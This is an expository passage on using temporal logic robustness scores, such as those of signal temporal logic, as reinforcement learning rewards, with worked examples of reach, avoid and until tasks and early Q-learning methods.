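# Temporal logic scores as reinforcement learning rewards: eventually, always and until

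## Background: rewards, policies and statements about time

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about how conditions change over time, such as "the robot eventually reaches the dock and never touches the stairs". Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to receive more. Since 2016 researchers have used temporal logic formulas as reinforcement learning objectives. They use the formula to compute a number that measures how strongly a run of the system satisfies or violates it, and train the controller to make that number large. They do this because an engineer can usually state a robot's task in one sentence, but rewards that specify the same task are hard to find.

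### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. At each time step the system is in a state $s$ (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed), the agent picks an action $a$, and the system moves to a next state $s'$. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The sequence of states is called a trajectory. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, and in the standard setting its only input is the current state.

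After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that depends, in the definition of *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), on the state, the action and the state that follows. The agent's goal is to maximize the discounted sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting gives the agent a reason to collect reward sooner rather than later, as *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) notes. It also keeps the sum finite when rewards are bounded and the run never ends.

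The value function $V(s)$ is the best expected discounted sum attainable from state $s$. The Q function $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity after a given first action $a$. Both obey a Bellman equation, which gives a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) writes it in the common form

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

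where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible next states, and $V(s)$ is simply the largest $Q(s,a)$ over the available actions. An agent that knows $Q$ needs no further planning: it takes the action with the highest number.

Suppose a warehouse robot has two routes to its goal. The short route takes two steps and passes through a hazard cell, where the robot hits a shelf but can drive on. The detour takes eight steps and has no hazards. The robot gets a reward of 5 for reaching the goal, which ends the run, −2 for entering the hazard cell, and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) uses the same amounts in a hand-made reward for a simulated arm. Let the discount factor be $\gamma = 0.9$.

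The Bellman equation lets us compute values backwards from the goal. In the hazard cell the robot is one step from a reward of 5, so that cell has value 5, and at the start the short way has $Q = -2 + 0.9 \times 5 = 2.5$. The last cell of the detour also has value 5, the one before it 4.5, and so on back to the start, where the detour has $Q = 0.9^7 \times 5 \approx 2.39$. The highest-valued action at the start is therefore to drive into the shelf. A learning agent has no map and must estimate these values from experience, so it crashes more reliably as its estimates improve.

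### What goes wrong with a sum

That calculation is correct, but a sum of rewards lets a gain in one term offset a loss in another. Under the requirement "reach the goal and never crash", reaching the goal cannot make up for a crash.

The obvious fix is a larger penalty, and in this warehouse a penalty of 3 is enough. Suppose, though, that the fourth step of the detour carries a 10% risk of sliding into a hazard, which incurs the penalty but loses no time, and that the robot can also stand still forever for a reward of 0. With a penalty below about 2.3, the best policy goes through the shelf. A penalty above about 32.8 makes the detour's expected return negative, so the best policy never leaves the start, even though the detour would finish the task without a slip nine times in ten. Between these values, the robot behaves as intended. If the detour takes twenty steps instead of eight, the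 workable range shrinks to roughly 4.1 to 9.3, and a penalty of 3 is too small. Designers find such ranges by trial and may have to find them again when the layout, the discount or the probabilities change.

Rewards that recur at every step can make this trade-off worse. If the robot receives 5 for each step at the goal and loses 2 for each step inside an obstacle, then, ignoring the discount, cutting through an obstacle increases the total reward if it saves one step for each step of contact. Li and colleagues also tried a smooth reward on the same arm, $-c_1 d_g + c_2(d_{o_1} + d_{o_2})$, where $d_g$ is the distance to the goal and $d_{o_1}$ and $d_{o_2}$ are distances to obstacles. No choice of the weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ marks the boundary between a near miss and a collision.

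Several groups have criticized summed objectives in general. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls cumulative objectives "not suitable to encode temporal logic requirements". *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* studies tasks where the agent must reach a goal safely at the lowest cost, and finds that the usual weighted sum of goal, safety and cost yields suboptimal policies. These criticisms don't apply to sums of quantities that can be traded off against each other, as fuel and travel time often can.

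A reward of 1 at the end of a successful run and 0 otherwise needs no weights. It matches the task, but an untrained agent that never succeeds by chance gets 0 on every attempt and has nothing to learn from. In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) describe earlier methods for temporal logic tasks as facing a trade-off between sparse yes-or-no rewards, which slow learning, and dense hand-made rewards, which can lead the agent away from the task.

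### Predicates and operators

A temporal logic formula is built from predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on the current state. For example, "the arm is within 0.2 of the goal" is true when $d_g$, the arm's distance from the goal, is less than 0.2. A numerical condition like this also has a margin, here $0.2 - d_g$, which is positive when the arm is closer than 0.2 and negative when it is farther away. Margins are used later to score whole formulas, but for now only true and false matter.

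Operators combine predicates into statements about a trajectory:

| Symbol | In words | True at step t when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | not p | p is false at t |
| p ∧ q | p and q | both are true at t |
| p ∨ q | p or q | at least one is true at t |
| X p | next p | p is true at step t + 1 |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at t or at some later step |
| G p | always p | p is true at t and at every later step |
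| p U q | p until q | q is true at t or at some later step, and p is true from t up to and including that step |

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trajectory's first step. Some operators are shorthand for combinations of others. F p means "true U p", and G p means ¬F ¬p, since a condition always holds exactly when it never fails.

The order of nesting changes a formula's meaning. F G p means that p holds forever from some time on, as when a robot parks at its dock. G F p means that p holds infinitely often, as when a robot on patrol keeps leaving the dock and returning to it. Similarly, F r1 ∧ F r2 requires that both goals be reached, possibly at different times, whereas F (r1 ∧ r2) requires both at once, which is impossible if they are in different rooms.

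These languages come from logic and reached engineering through software. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed using temporal reasoning to prove programs correct, and reduced most notions of correctness to two. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the execution, for example that two processes are never in their critical sections together. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow. Eventuality suited programs such as operating systems, which normally never halt and so have no final output to check. "Every request eventually gets a response" becomes G (request → F response), where the arrow means "if … then". The paper has F and G but not the until operator, which the logician Hans Kamp had introduced in 1968 and which later became standard in linear temporal logic.

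Pnueli did not address how soon the response must come, and the states in that work were program states, with no special treatment of real-valued quantities such as voltage or distance. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković addressed both in 2004 with signal temporal logic (STL), a logic over real-valued signals whose operators can carry time limits. For instance, F[0,600] p means that p comes true within 600 time units. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, gives a typical requirement for a circuit: a signal x must always stay between −6 and 6, and whenever a trigger rises, x must within 600 time units come between −1 and 1 and remain there for at least 300. Apart from the trigger, the requirement needs only two numerical predicates and the operators G and F with time limits.

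Definitions of until differ on when p must hold. Li and colleagues require p only before the step at which q comes true. Sharpless, So and colleagues also require it at that step, as the table does, while Maler and Ničković do not require it at the start or at the moment q comes true. These differences can change the answer, for example when part of the goal area lies inside the hazard. The meanings of G and F also depend on the length of the trajectory. Over an endless run, G means forever, but in a training episode of 200 steps it means until the episode ends, and F requires its condition to come true by then.

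### Reaching and avoiding

Let r be the predicate "at the goal" and q the predicate "outside the hazard". Four tasks will recur throughout:

- Reach, F r: get to the goal at some time.
- Avoid, G q: stay out of the hazard at all times.
- Reach-avoid, q U r: get to the goal, and stay out of the hazard until then.
- Reach-always-avoid, F r ∧ G q: get to the goal, and stay out of the hazard both before and after.

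Four short trajectories separate them.

| Trajectory | F r | G q | q U r | F r ∧ G q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor, floor, goal, floor | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| floor, goal, hazard, floor | yes | no | yes | no |
| floor, hazard, goal, floor | yes | no | no | no |
| floor, floor, floor, floor | no | yes | no | no |

The second trajectory satisfies reach-avoid, because "until" requires the robot to stay safe only until it arrives, but it fails reach-always-avoid. Every trajectory that satisfies reach-always-avoid also satisfies reach-avoid, but not the other way round. If the episode ends on arrival, the two tasks coincide, so we can't tell from a simulator built that way which one an agent has learned. If the episode continues, the difference can be serious. In *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026)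 train a simulated F-16 to fly into a target airspace. A policy that satisfied only reach-avoid could crash the aircraft once inside.

Reach, avoid and reach-avoid also have a long history in control theory, where Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is used to compute the states from which a system can complete such a task even against the worst disturbance. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, list five standard tasks with a deadline: these three, being in a given set at the final moment, and doing that while respecting a constraint on the way. Reach-always-avoid is not among the five. They also point out that avoid is not a special case of reach-avoid. The "until" in reach-avoid requires the system to reach a target, while the "always" in avoid does not.

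### When the past matters

When the warehouse robot is at its goal, its position is not enough to tell whether it has completed "reach the goal and never crash" so far. A robot that took the detour and a robot that went through the shelf are now in the same cell, but only the first should receive a reward of 1 for success. Such a reward is history-dependent, or non-Markovian, because it depends on past states as well as the current one. The robot's movement is still Markov, and so is each predicate. The dependence on the past comes from how the formula combines the predicates.

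Many learning algorithms improve an action by using the reward still to come after it. Li and colleagues observed that a reward for a whole formula does not provide a remaining reward at each time step. They computed the reward once, at the end of the trajectory, and used that value to update the policy at every time step.

The best action can also depend on the past. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues give an example for reach-reach, the task F r1 ∧ F r2 of visiting two goals in either order. An agent stands in a middle state with one goal on each side. A deterministic policy that takes only the current state as input must choose the same side on every visit, so it reaches only one goal. An agent that records which goal it has visited can then go to the other.

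In the reach-always-avoid example, the agent can easily avoid a fire, but the only way to the target leads over a traffic cone, a milder hazard. Crossing the cone makes sense only if the agent has not yet reached the target, so the agent needs to remember whether it has. The example depends on the hazards differing in severity. If hazards were simply present or absent and the dynamics were deterministic, the agent could do without this memory, because heading safely for the target again would do no harm.

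The three simpler tasks need no record of the past, even when harm comes in degrees. In reach-avoid, for instance, nothing that happens after arrival counts, so an agent still on its way can act on its current state alone. For the two combined tasks, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues add two numbers to the state and prove that, in their deterministic setting, knowing more about the past would not improve the best policy. In reach-always-avoid, the two numbers are the best reward and the worst penalty so far.

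## Turning a formula into a number

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show by how much a run satisfies a formula. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) compare two signals under the requirement that whenever the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both satisfy it, but the second barely does, and a little noise makes it fail. Fainekos and Pappas instead assigned each pair of a formula and a signal a number, called the robustness or score. They worked in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL whose predicates stand for regions of the state space. In 2010, Donzé and Maler restated the score for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* and added a second score for timing.

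### The recursive definition

Write $\rho(A,t)$ for the score of formula $A$ on a given trajectory from step $t$ onwards. The score of the whole trajectory is $\rho(A,0)$. The definition starts from the margins of the predicates and has one rule for each operator:

| Formula | Score at step t |
|---|---|
| predicate p | the margin of p at step t |
| ¬A | $-\rho(A,t)$ |
| A ∧ B | $\min(\rho(A,t),\ \rho(B,t))$ |
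| A ∨ B | $\max(\rho(A,t),\ \rho(B,t))$ |
| X A | $\rho(A,t+1)$ |
| F A | the maximum of $\rho(A,t')$ over all steps $t' \ge t$ |
| G A | the minimum of $\rho(A,t')$ over all steps $t' \ge t$ |

An "and" is only as strong as its weaker part, so it takes the minimum. An "or" needs just one part, so it takes the maximum. Always is an "and" over all remaining steps, and eventually is an "or" over them. Until combines the two:

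$$\rho(A\ \mathrm{U}\ B,\,t) = \max_{t' \ge t}\ \min\Big(\rho(B,t'),\ \min_{t \le s \le t'} \rho(A,s)\Big).$$

For each possible arrival step $t'$, the inner part takes the lowest of the goal score at $t'$ and the safety scores on the way there. The outer maximum then takes the highest of these values across all arrival steps.

Donzé and Maler reach this definition by first writing true as +1 and false as −1. A minimum then computes "and", a maximum computes "or" and a minus sign computes "not", so the rules above give ordinary truth values. They then replace each predicate's ±1 with its margin, and the same rules give the score.

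Time limits only narrow the range of steps. F[a,b] A takes its maximum over steps $t+a$ to $t+b$, G[a,b] A takes its minimum over the same steps, and A U[a,b] B allows B to be reached only within them. If the window lies entirely beyond the end of the recording, Fainekos and Pappas set the maximum over no steps to −∞ and the minimum over no steps to +∞. "Eventually" then gets the worst possible score and "always" the best, so a learning algorithm can receive these extreme scores just because an episode was too short, unless someone checks the episode length.

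### A run of five steps

Suppose a robot's margins over five steps are as follows.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal margin (r) | −3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Safety margin (q) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The robot is in the goal area at steps 2 and 3, then leaves it and ends up in the hazard at step 4. Reach (F r) scores 2, the largest goal margin. Avoid (G q) scores −1, the smallest safety margin. Reach-always-avoid (F r ∧ G q) scores −1, the smaller of those two scores.

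Reach-avoid, q U r, takes more work, because each step is a candidate for the arrival.

| Arrival step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal margin on arrival | −3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Smallest safety margin, arrival included | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Smaller of the two | −3 | −1 | **0.5** | **0.5** | −2 |
| Smallest safety margin, arrival left out | +∞ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smaller of that and the goal margin | −3 | −1 | **1** | 0.5 | −2 |

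Reach-avoid scores 0.5 if the robot must be safe at the arrival step and 1 if it doesn't have to be. Both scores are positive, but the reach-always-avoid score is negative because of the hazard at step 4.

Each of these scores equals the margin of one predicate at one moment, so moving the robot deeper into the goal at step 2 would leave the reach-always-avoid score at −1. The score accurately measures the worst failure but is a poor guide to progress elsewhere, so several later scores replace the minimum and maximum.

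Formulas with deadlines or nested operators are scored the same way. F[0,1] r scores −1 because the robot has not reached the goal by step 1, and G[0,3] q scores 0.5 because the crash comes after step 3. The score for G F r is found by taking the largest goal margin from each step onward (2, 2, 2, 1, −2) and then the smallest of these, −2. F G r also scores −2. The two formulas mean different things over an endless run, but on a finite run both reduce to the margin at the last step. A learner trained on short episodes therefore gets the same reward whether the task is "keep coming back to the dock" (G F r) or "park at the dock" (F G r).

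### Must the arrival step be safe?

Even papers by largely the same authors differ on this point. Sharpless, So and colleagues include the arrival step, following the convention in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, while *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out. Donzé and Maler include the moment of arrival in their yes-or-no until but not in their quantitative until. In continuous time, with margins that change continuously, the two versions differ only if the robot starts in the goal, because otherwise the safety margin approaches its arrival value as the robot nears the goal. With discrete steps, they can differ at any arrival.

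Where the goal area overlaps the hazard, the two versions' scores can even have different signs. If the safety margin at step 2 is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the version that includes the arrival step scores −0.5 and the other still scores 1.

Making safety part of the goal turns the more lenient version into the stricter one. The lenient score of q U (q ∧ r), which leaves the arrival step out of the safety check, equals the strict score of q U r, which includes it. Fainekos and Pappas define their "matching" until this way. Their basic until is even more lenient, exempting both the first moment and the last from the check.

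Definitions of "until" with a time window differ in when the safety check starts. In Donzé and Maler's q U[a,b] r, the robot must be safe from the current moment until it arrives. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) starts the check only when the window opens, as does the yes-or-no definition in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). A robot that hits something before the window opens can therefore satisfy the formula in either 2026 paper but not Donzé and Maler's. Both 2026 papers also require the robot to be safe at the step when it arrives.

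### What the sign tells us

Fainekos and Pappas proved that the score is sound, meaning that a positive score implies the formula is true and a negative score implies it is false. The proof builds the formula up from its predicates, whose margins have the right sign by definition. The smaller of two numbers is positive exactly when both are, the larger is positive exactly when at least one is, and a minus sign swaps positive and negative just as "not" swaps true and false, so the rules preserve the correct sign at each step. The proof uses only the signs of the margins, so soundness still holds if a margin is doubled, or squashed into the range from −1 to 1 while keeping its sign, even though the score changes.

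A score of exactly zero doesn't determine whether the formula is satisfied. The state is then on the boundary of some region, and its distance to the boundary is zero whether or not the region includes the boundary, so papers choose a convention. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfied, as do both 2026 papers by Sharpless, So and their co-authors. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) requires a score above zero.

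Neither convention is fully consistent with the rule for "not". If p has margin 0, then ¬p has score 0 too, so the first convention counts both as satisfied and the second counts neither, while in logic exactly one of them is true. Endless runs cause another problem. Fainekos and Pappas mention the signal $e^{-t}$, which approaches 0 but never reaches it. "Eventually at most 0" is false for this signal, but its margin $-e^{-t}$ gets arbitrarily close to 0, so the score, strictly a least upper bound, is 0. To rule out such cases, So and colleagues assume that margins take only finitely many values.

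An exact zero is rare with real-valued margins but common when a yes-or-no goal is coded as 1 and 0, as So and colleagues do in one example. Under that coding, a run that never reaches the goal scores 0, which their stated convention would count as a success. Coding the goal as 1 and −1 avoids the problem.

### How far a run can move

The size of the score matters too, under the stronger condition that every margin is a signed distance. This is the distance to the nearest point outside the region if the state is inside it, and minus the distance to the nearest point inside if the state is outside. Fainekos and Pappas showed that, under this condition, if a run has score $\varepsilon \neq 0$, every run less than $|\varepsilon|$ away from it at every step gives the formula the same truth value.

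In ordinary space, if the state moves by at most $\delta$, its distance to a boundary changes by at most $\delta$. If several numbers each change by at most $\delta$, their minimum and maximum also change by at most $\delta$. The score of the whole formula therefore changes by at most $\delta$, so it cannot cross zero while $\delta$ is below $|\varepsilon|$.

If the margins in the five-step example are distances in metres, any run that stays less than half a metre from this one at every step also reaches the goal safely, even under the stricter until. Any run that stays less than one metre away at every step also fails reach-always-avoid. These limits apply to the trajectory's deviation, not to the size of the push that caused it, and a small push at step 0 may grow into a large deviation by step 3. To use the score as a guarantee against disturbances, an engineer also needs a bound on how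 far disturbances can move the system. Fainekos and Pappas explicitly require the signals to remain within some $\delta$ of the nominal signal and the score to exceed $\delta$.

Donzé and Maler allow any function of the state as a margin, so their version of the theorem limits how far the margins move rather than how far the states move. In their example predicate, $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2 \ge 0$, moving the state by 1 in the worst direction changes the margin by $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. A score of 1 therefore protects against state movements of up to about 0.45. Dividing the margin by $\sqrt{5}$ turns it into a true distance. The theorem for margins also covers errors in the thresholds. If the formula puts the edge of the hazard in slightly the wrong place, the truth value is still correct as long as every margin is off by less than the score.

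Even with true distances, the score can understate how far a run could move. Fainekos and Pappas take a signal that stays at 0 and require it always to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal has 2 units of room on each side. The score is only 1, because it is the larger of the two separate margins and both are 1. In a more extreme example, the ranges are "at least 0" and "at most 0". No signal can violate that requirement, but the constant signal scores 0. The score is too low because "or" lets a signal leave one range while it is inside the other, and the score measures the room in only one range at a time. The score never overstates the room a run has, and it is exact for satisfied formulas built only from predicates, "and" and "always".

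### Margins in different units

The recursive definition compares margins, so their scales matter. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) balance a pole on a simulated cart under the formula G(|x| < 0.1 ∧ |θ| < 12°), where x is the cart's displacement from the centre of the track and θ is the pole's angle from vertical. They note that the score cannot exceed 0.1, the margin of a perfectly centred cart.

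The unit used for the angle has a large effect on the score. In degrees, a centred cart with its pole leaning at 11.9° scores 0.1, the same as one with its pole upright. In radians, the angle limit is about 0.21, and the score starts to fall when the pole leans past about 6.3°. The same runs satisfy the formula in either unit, but a learner would get quite different rewards.

*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard STL score has no direct physical interpretation when it mixes physical units. It suggests dividing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds. For the cart, the margins might become 1 − |x|/0.1 and 1 − |θ|/12. Perfect balance then scores 1, and the pole at 11.9° scores less than 0.01. Dividing by a positive number keeps the sign correct, but the score no longer measures a distance in the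 original space.

Someone still has to choose the scales, which brings back part of the tuning that summed rewards require. A bad choice does less harm than it would with summed rewards, because it cannot give a positive score to a run in which the pole passes 12°. It can still make a learner neglect the pole's lean until it is almost too late.

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) uses the ranges of the signals to scale the score of the whole formula to between 0 and 1. The scaling depends on the run being scored, so a run with a lower scaled score than another is not necessarily closer to violating the formula in absolute terms.

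### Time robustness

Runs with very different timing can have the same score. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must become positive at some moment within a window. The first is positive for much of the window, the second has one short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. All three have the same peak, so they have the same score, but a slight delay would make the third signal become positive only after the deadline.

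In the five-step run, F[0,2] r and F[0,3] r both score 2, even though the robot arrives at step 2, exactly at the first deadline and one step before the second.

Donzé and Maler's time robustness measures this slack. For a predicate, they replace the margin by the length of time over which its truth value has stayed the same:

$$\theta^-(p,t) = \pm\max\{d \ge 0 : p \text{ has the same truth value throughout } [t-d,\,t]\},$$

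with a plus sign if p is true at t and a minus sign if it is false. This is the left version, which counts back from t. The right version, $\theta^+$, counts forward over $[t, t+d]$. The rules for minimum, maximum and sign then combine these numbers exactly as they combine margins.

In the example, r is true at steps 2 and 3. At step 2 it has only just become true, so $\theta^-$ is 0, and at step 3 it is 1. F[0,2] r therefore has left time robustness 0 and F[0,3] r has 1, which matches the slack. In general, if $\theta^- = s$, a delay of less than s in when predicates change truth value does not change the formula's truth value. The same holds for $\theta^+$ when the changes come early.

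Slack in time often trades off against slack in space. Donzé and Maler describe this by requiring each predicate to hold with a margin of c instead of 0, then recomputing time robustness. With c = 1, the robot's goal condition holds at steps 2 and 3, and F[0,3] r still tolerates one step of delay. With c = 2, the condition holds only at step 2, and the formula tolerates no delay.

Each version covers shifts in one direction only. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) notes that neither can handle one predicate changing early while another changes late, and defines a combined measure that can. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) shifts the truth value of the whole formula in time, whereas Donzé and Maler shift each predicate separately. The two approaches can give different numbers. Suppose p holds at steps 0 and 1, and q at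 steps 1 and 2. Then p ∨ q holds at all three steps, and counting forward from step 0 gives the whole formula a value of 2. The predicates have values 1 and 0, whose maximum is 1. Wang and colleagues define time robustness for the whole formula and also state the minimum and maximum rules for it, but this example shows that the rules give only bounds under that definition.

Their paper uses the measure for reinforcement learning, with two objectives. The first is the probability that a run's time robustness reaches a chosen threshold, and the second is the expected value of the worst ordinary score over all delays up to a limit. They consider only delays because, they argue, delays are more common in practice than early events.

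### Identities for a fixed trajectory

On any single trajectory, the score of a compound formula follows from the scores of its parts:

$$\rho(A \wedge B) = \min(\rho(A), \rho(B)), \qquad \rho(A \vee B) = \max(\rho(A), \rho(B)).$$

These hold by definition for any formulas A and B. In particular, the reach-always-avoid score is the smaller of the reach score and the avoid score, and the reach-reach score is the smaller of the two reach scores.

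Other identities hold because minimum and maximum follow many of the same laws as "and" and "or". Two minima can be taken in either order, so G(A ∧ B) has the same score as G A ∧ G B. Likewise, F(A ∨ B) has the same score as F A ∨ F B. Since $-\max(a,b) = \min(-a,-b)$, G A = ¬F ¬A holds for scores as well as for truth values.

Swapping a minimum and a maximum, by contrast, can change the score. The formula F(r ∧ q) requires a single step that is both in the goal and safe. In the five-step run it scores 1, from step 3. The formula F r ∧ F q scores 2, because its goal margin can come from step 2 and its safety margin from step 0. The first score is never higher than the second.

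Until has an identity that links each step to the next. If the arrival step must be safe,

$$\rho(q\ \mathrm{U}\ r,\,t) = \min\big(q_t,\ \max(r_t,\ \rho(q\ \mathrm{U}\ r,\,t+1))\big),$$

where $q_t$ and $r_t$ are the margins at step t. The robot must be safe now, and it must either be at the goal now or complete the task from the next step on. Working backwards from step 4 gives −2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and finally 0.5 at step 0, as before. If the arrival step need not be safe, the right-hand side becomes $\max(r_t, \min(q_t, \rho(q\ \mathrm{U}\ r,\,t+1)))$, and the same calculation gives −2, 1, 2, 1, 1. Both equations resemble a Bellman equation, except that the trajectory is already fixed and there is no action to choose.

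Sharpless, So and colleagues also prove several equivalences that rewrite a conjunction as a single until. One consequence is that F r ∧ G q is equivalent to q U (r ∧ G q): stay safe until reaching the goal at a moment from which the rest of the run is safe too. Another equivalence covers two reach-avoid tasks at once:

$$(q_1\,\mathrm{U}\,r_1) \wedge (q_2\,\mathrm{U}\,r_2) \;\equiv\; (q_1 \wedge q_2)\ \mathrm{U}\ \big((r_1 \wedge q_2\,\mathrm{U}\,r_2) \vee (r_2 \wedge q_1\,\mathrm{U}\,r_1)\big).$$

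The right-hand side separates the task by which goal comes first. Until then both safety conditions apply, and afterwards only the other task remains.

They prove these equivalences for truth values, but the scores agree too. On a finite run, a formula without negation scores at least c exactly when it is true after we tighten every predicate to "margin at least c". If two such formulas agree in truth value whatever their predicates mean, they still agree after this tightening, for every c, so their scores are equal.

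This argument fails for formulas with negation. The formula p ∨ ¬p is true on every run, but its score is the absolute value of p's margin, not +∞. For the same reason, (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q) is logically equivalent to p, but with margins of 2 for p and 0.5 for q it scores 0.5 instead of 2. An engineer who simplifies a specification using the ordinary rules of logic can therefore change the reward without changing the task.

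All these identities compare scores on the same run. They can fail when each score is maximized separately over the agent's actions, because the run that best reaches the goal may not be the one that best avoids the hazard.

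## The first learners rewarded by robustness

A robustness score describes a finished trajectory, but most reinforcement learning algorithms maximize the sum of rewards given after each action. Between 2016 and 2022, several groups trained agents on robustness and handled this mismatch in different ways, each with some drawback.

### Rewards at the end or at every step

The simplest method is to give no reward during the episode and the whole score at the end. Without discounting, maximizing the expected reward then also maximizes the expected score. But this reward is sparse, meaning it arrives rarely, which makes it a poor learning signal. An episode of 200 actions produces a single number, the margin of one predicate at one moment. If the robot clips a shelf at step 120 and does everything else well, all 200 actions get the same negative number, and the robot has to compare many runs to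 find out which action was at fault.

The alternative is to reward the agent with the current margin at every step. That gives plenty of feedback, but maximizing the sum of the margins is a different objective from maximizing their minimum or maximum.

| Task | Run | Margins at steps 0 to 4 | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid (G q) | stays clear | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Avoid (G q) | collides once | 0.5, 2, −1, 2, 2 | 5.5 | −1 |
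| Reach (F r) | enters the goal, then leaves | −3, −1, 1, −1, −3 | −7 | 1 |
| Reach (F r) | stops just outside | −3, −1, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −5.5 | −0.5 |

For both tasks, the run that violates the formula has the higher sum. In the first pair, three comfortable steps outweigh a collision, the same trade-off that sent the warehouse robot through the shelf. In the second pair, waiting just outside the goal has a higher sum than entering it and leaving again. More training would not help, because a learner that maximized the sum perfectly would choose the wrong run both times.

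### A window of recent states

In 2015, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* proposed using reinforcement learning to enforce STL formulas on a system with unknown dynamics. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) showed how to approximate the problem so that Q-learning could be applied. Q-learning keeps a table with one Q value for each state and action. After each action, it moves the entry for that state and action towards the reward just received plus the discounted best value in the next state.

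Their method covers formulas with a single outer operator, F[0,T] φ or G[0,T] φ, where the inner formula φ looks only a fixed time ahead. One of their examples is a patrol between two regions:

$$G_{[0,12]}\big(F_{[0,2]}\,A \wedge F_{[0,2]}\,B\big).$$

At every step from 0 to 12, the robot must visit both A and B within the next two steps. It takes three consecutive positions to tell whether the robot is keeping to this schedule, so Aksaray and colleagues replaced the state with a window of the last $\tau$ states. To find $\tau$, they compute how much future time is needed to evaluate φ (adding the upper time limits of nested operators and taking the larger value for "and" and "or"), divide by the length of a time step, round up, and add one. For the patrol this gives $\tau = 3$. A formula without nested temporal operators needs only the current state.

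The windows form a new Markov decision process, since each new window drops the oldest state and adds the latest one. Every full window has a score for φ, and the score of the whole run is the largest of these if the outer operator is F and the smallest if it is G.

That still leaves a maximum or minimum where Q-learning needs a sum. To get one, Aksaray and colleagues used the log-sum-exp approximation:

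$$L=\frac{\log\big(e^{\beta x_1}+\dots+e^{\beta x_n}\big)}{\beta},\qquad M\le L\le M+\frac{\log n}{\beta}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest of the numbers $x_1$ to $x_n$, and the designer chooses the positive constant $\beta$. The sum of exponentials is at least its largest term and at most $n$ times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ gives the two bounds. With $\beta = 50$ and eight terms, the error is at most 0.042. The same method approximates the minimum, because $\min(x_i) = -\max(-x_i)$.

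The logarithm only ever increases, so the run with the largest sum of exponentials also has the largest logarithm. The agent can drop the logarithm and maximize the sum, which means that each window earns its own reward:

$$e^{\beta\rho}\ \text{ for } F, \qquad -e^{-\beta\rho}\ \text{ for } G,$$

where $\rho$ is the window's score for φ. Applied to the two avoid runs in the table with $\beta = 50$, this reward adds up to about $-7\times10^{-11}$ for the run that stays clear and $-5\times10^{21}$ for the run with the collision, so the order is now correct. With $\beta = 0.5$ the totals are −3.89 and −3.53, and the collision wins again.

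A large $\beta$ makes the rewards very large. In the reach task below, a cell at the edge of the goal earns $e^{25}$, about $7\times10^{10}$, and the deepest cell earns $e^{75}$, about $4\times10^{32}$. Aksaray and colleagues warn that larger values of $\beta$ slow down Q-learning.

They also state, as a theorem, that the best policy for the approximate problem loses at most $\log(T-\tau+2)/\beta$ in expected score, where $T-\tau+2$ is the number of windows. The proof assumes that maximizing the expected sum is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of the sum. This is true if each policy has only one possible outcome, but it can fail when outcomes are random, which is the case the theorem is meant for.

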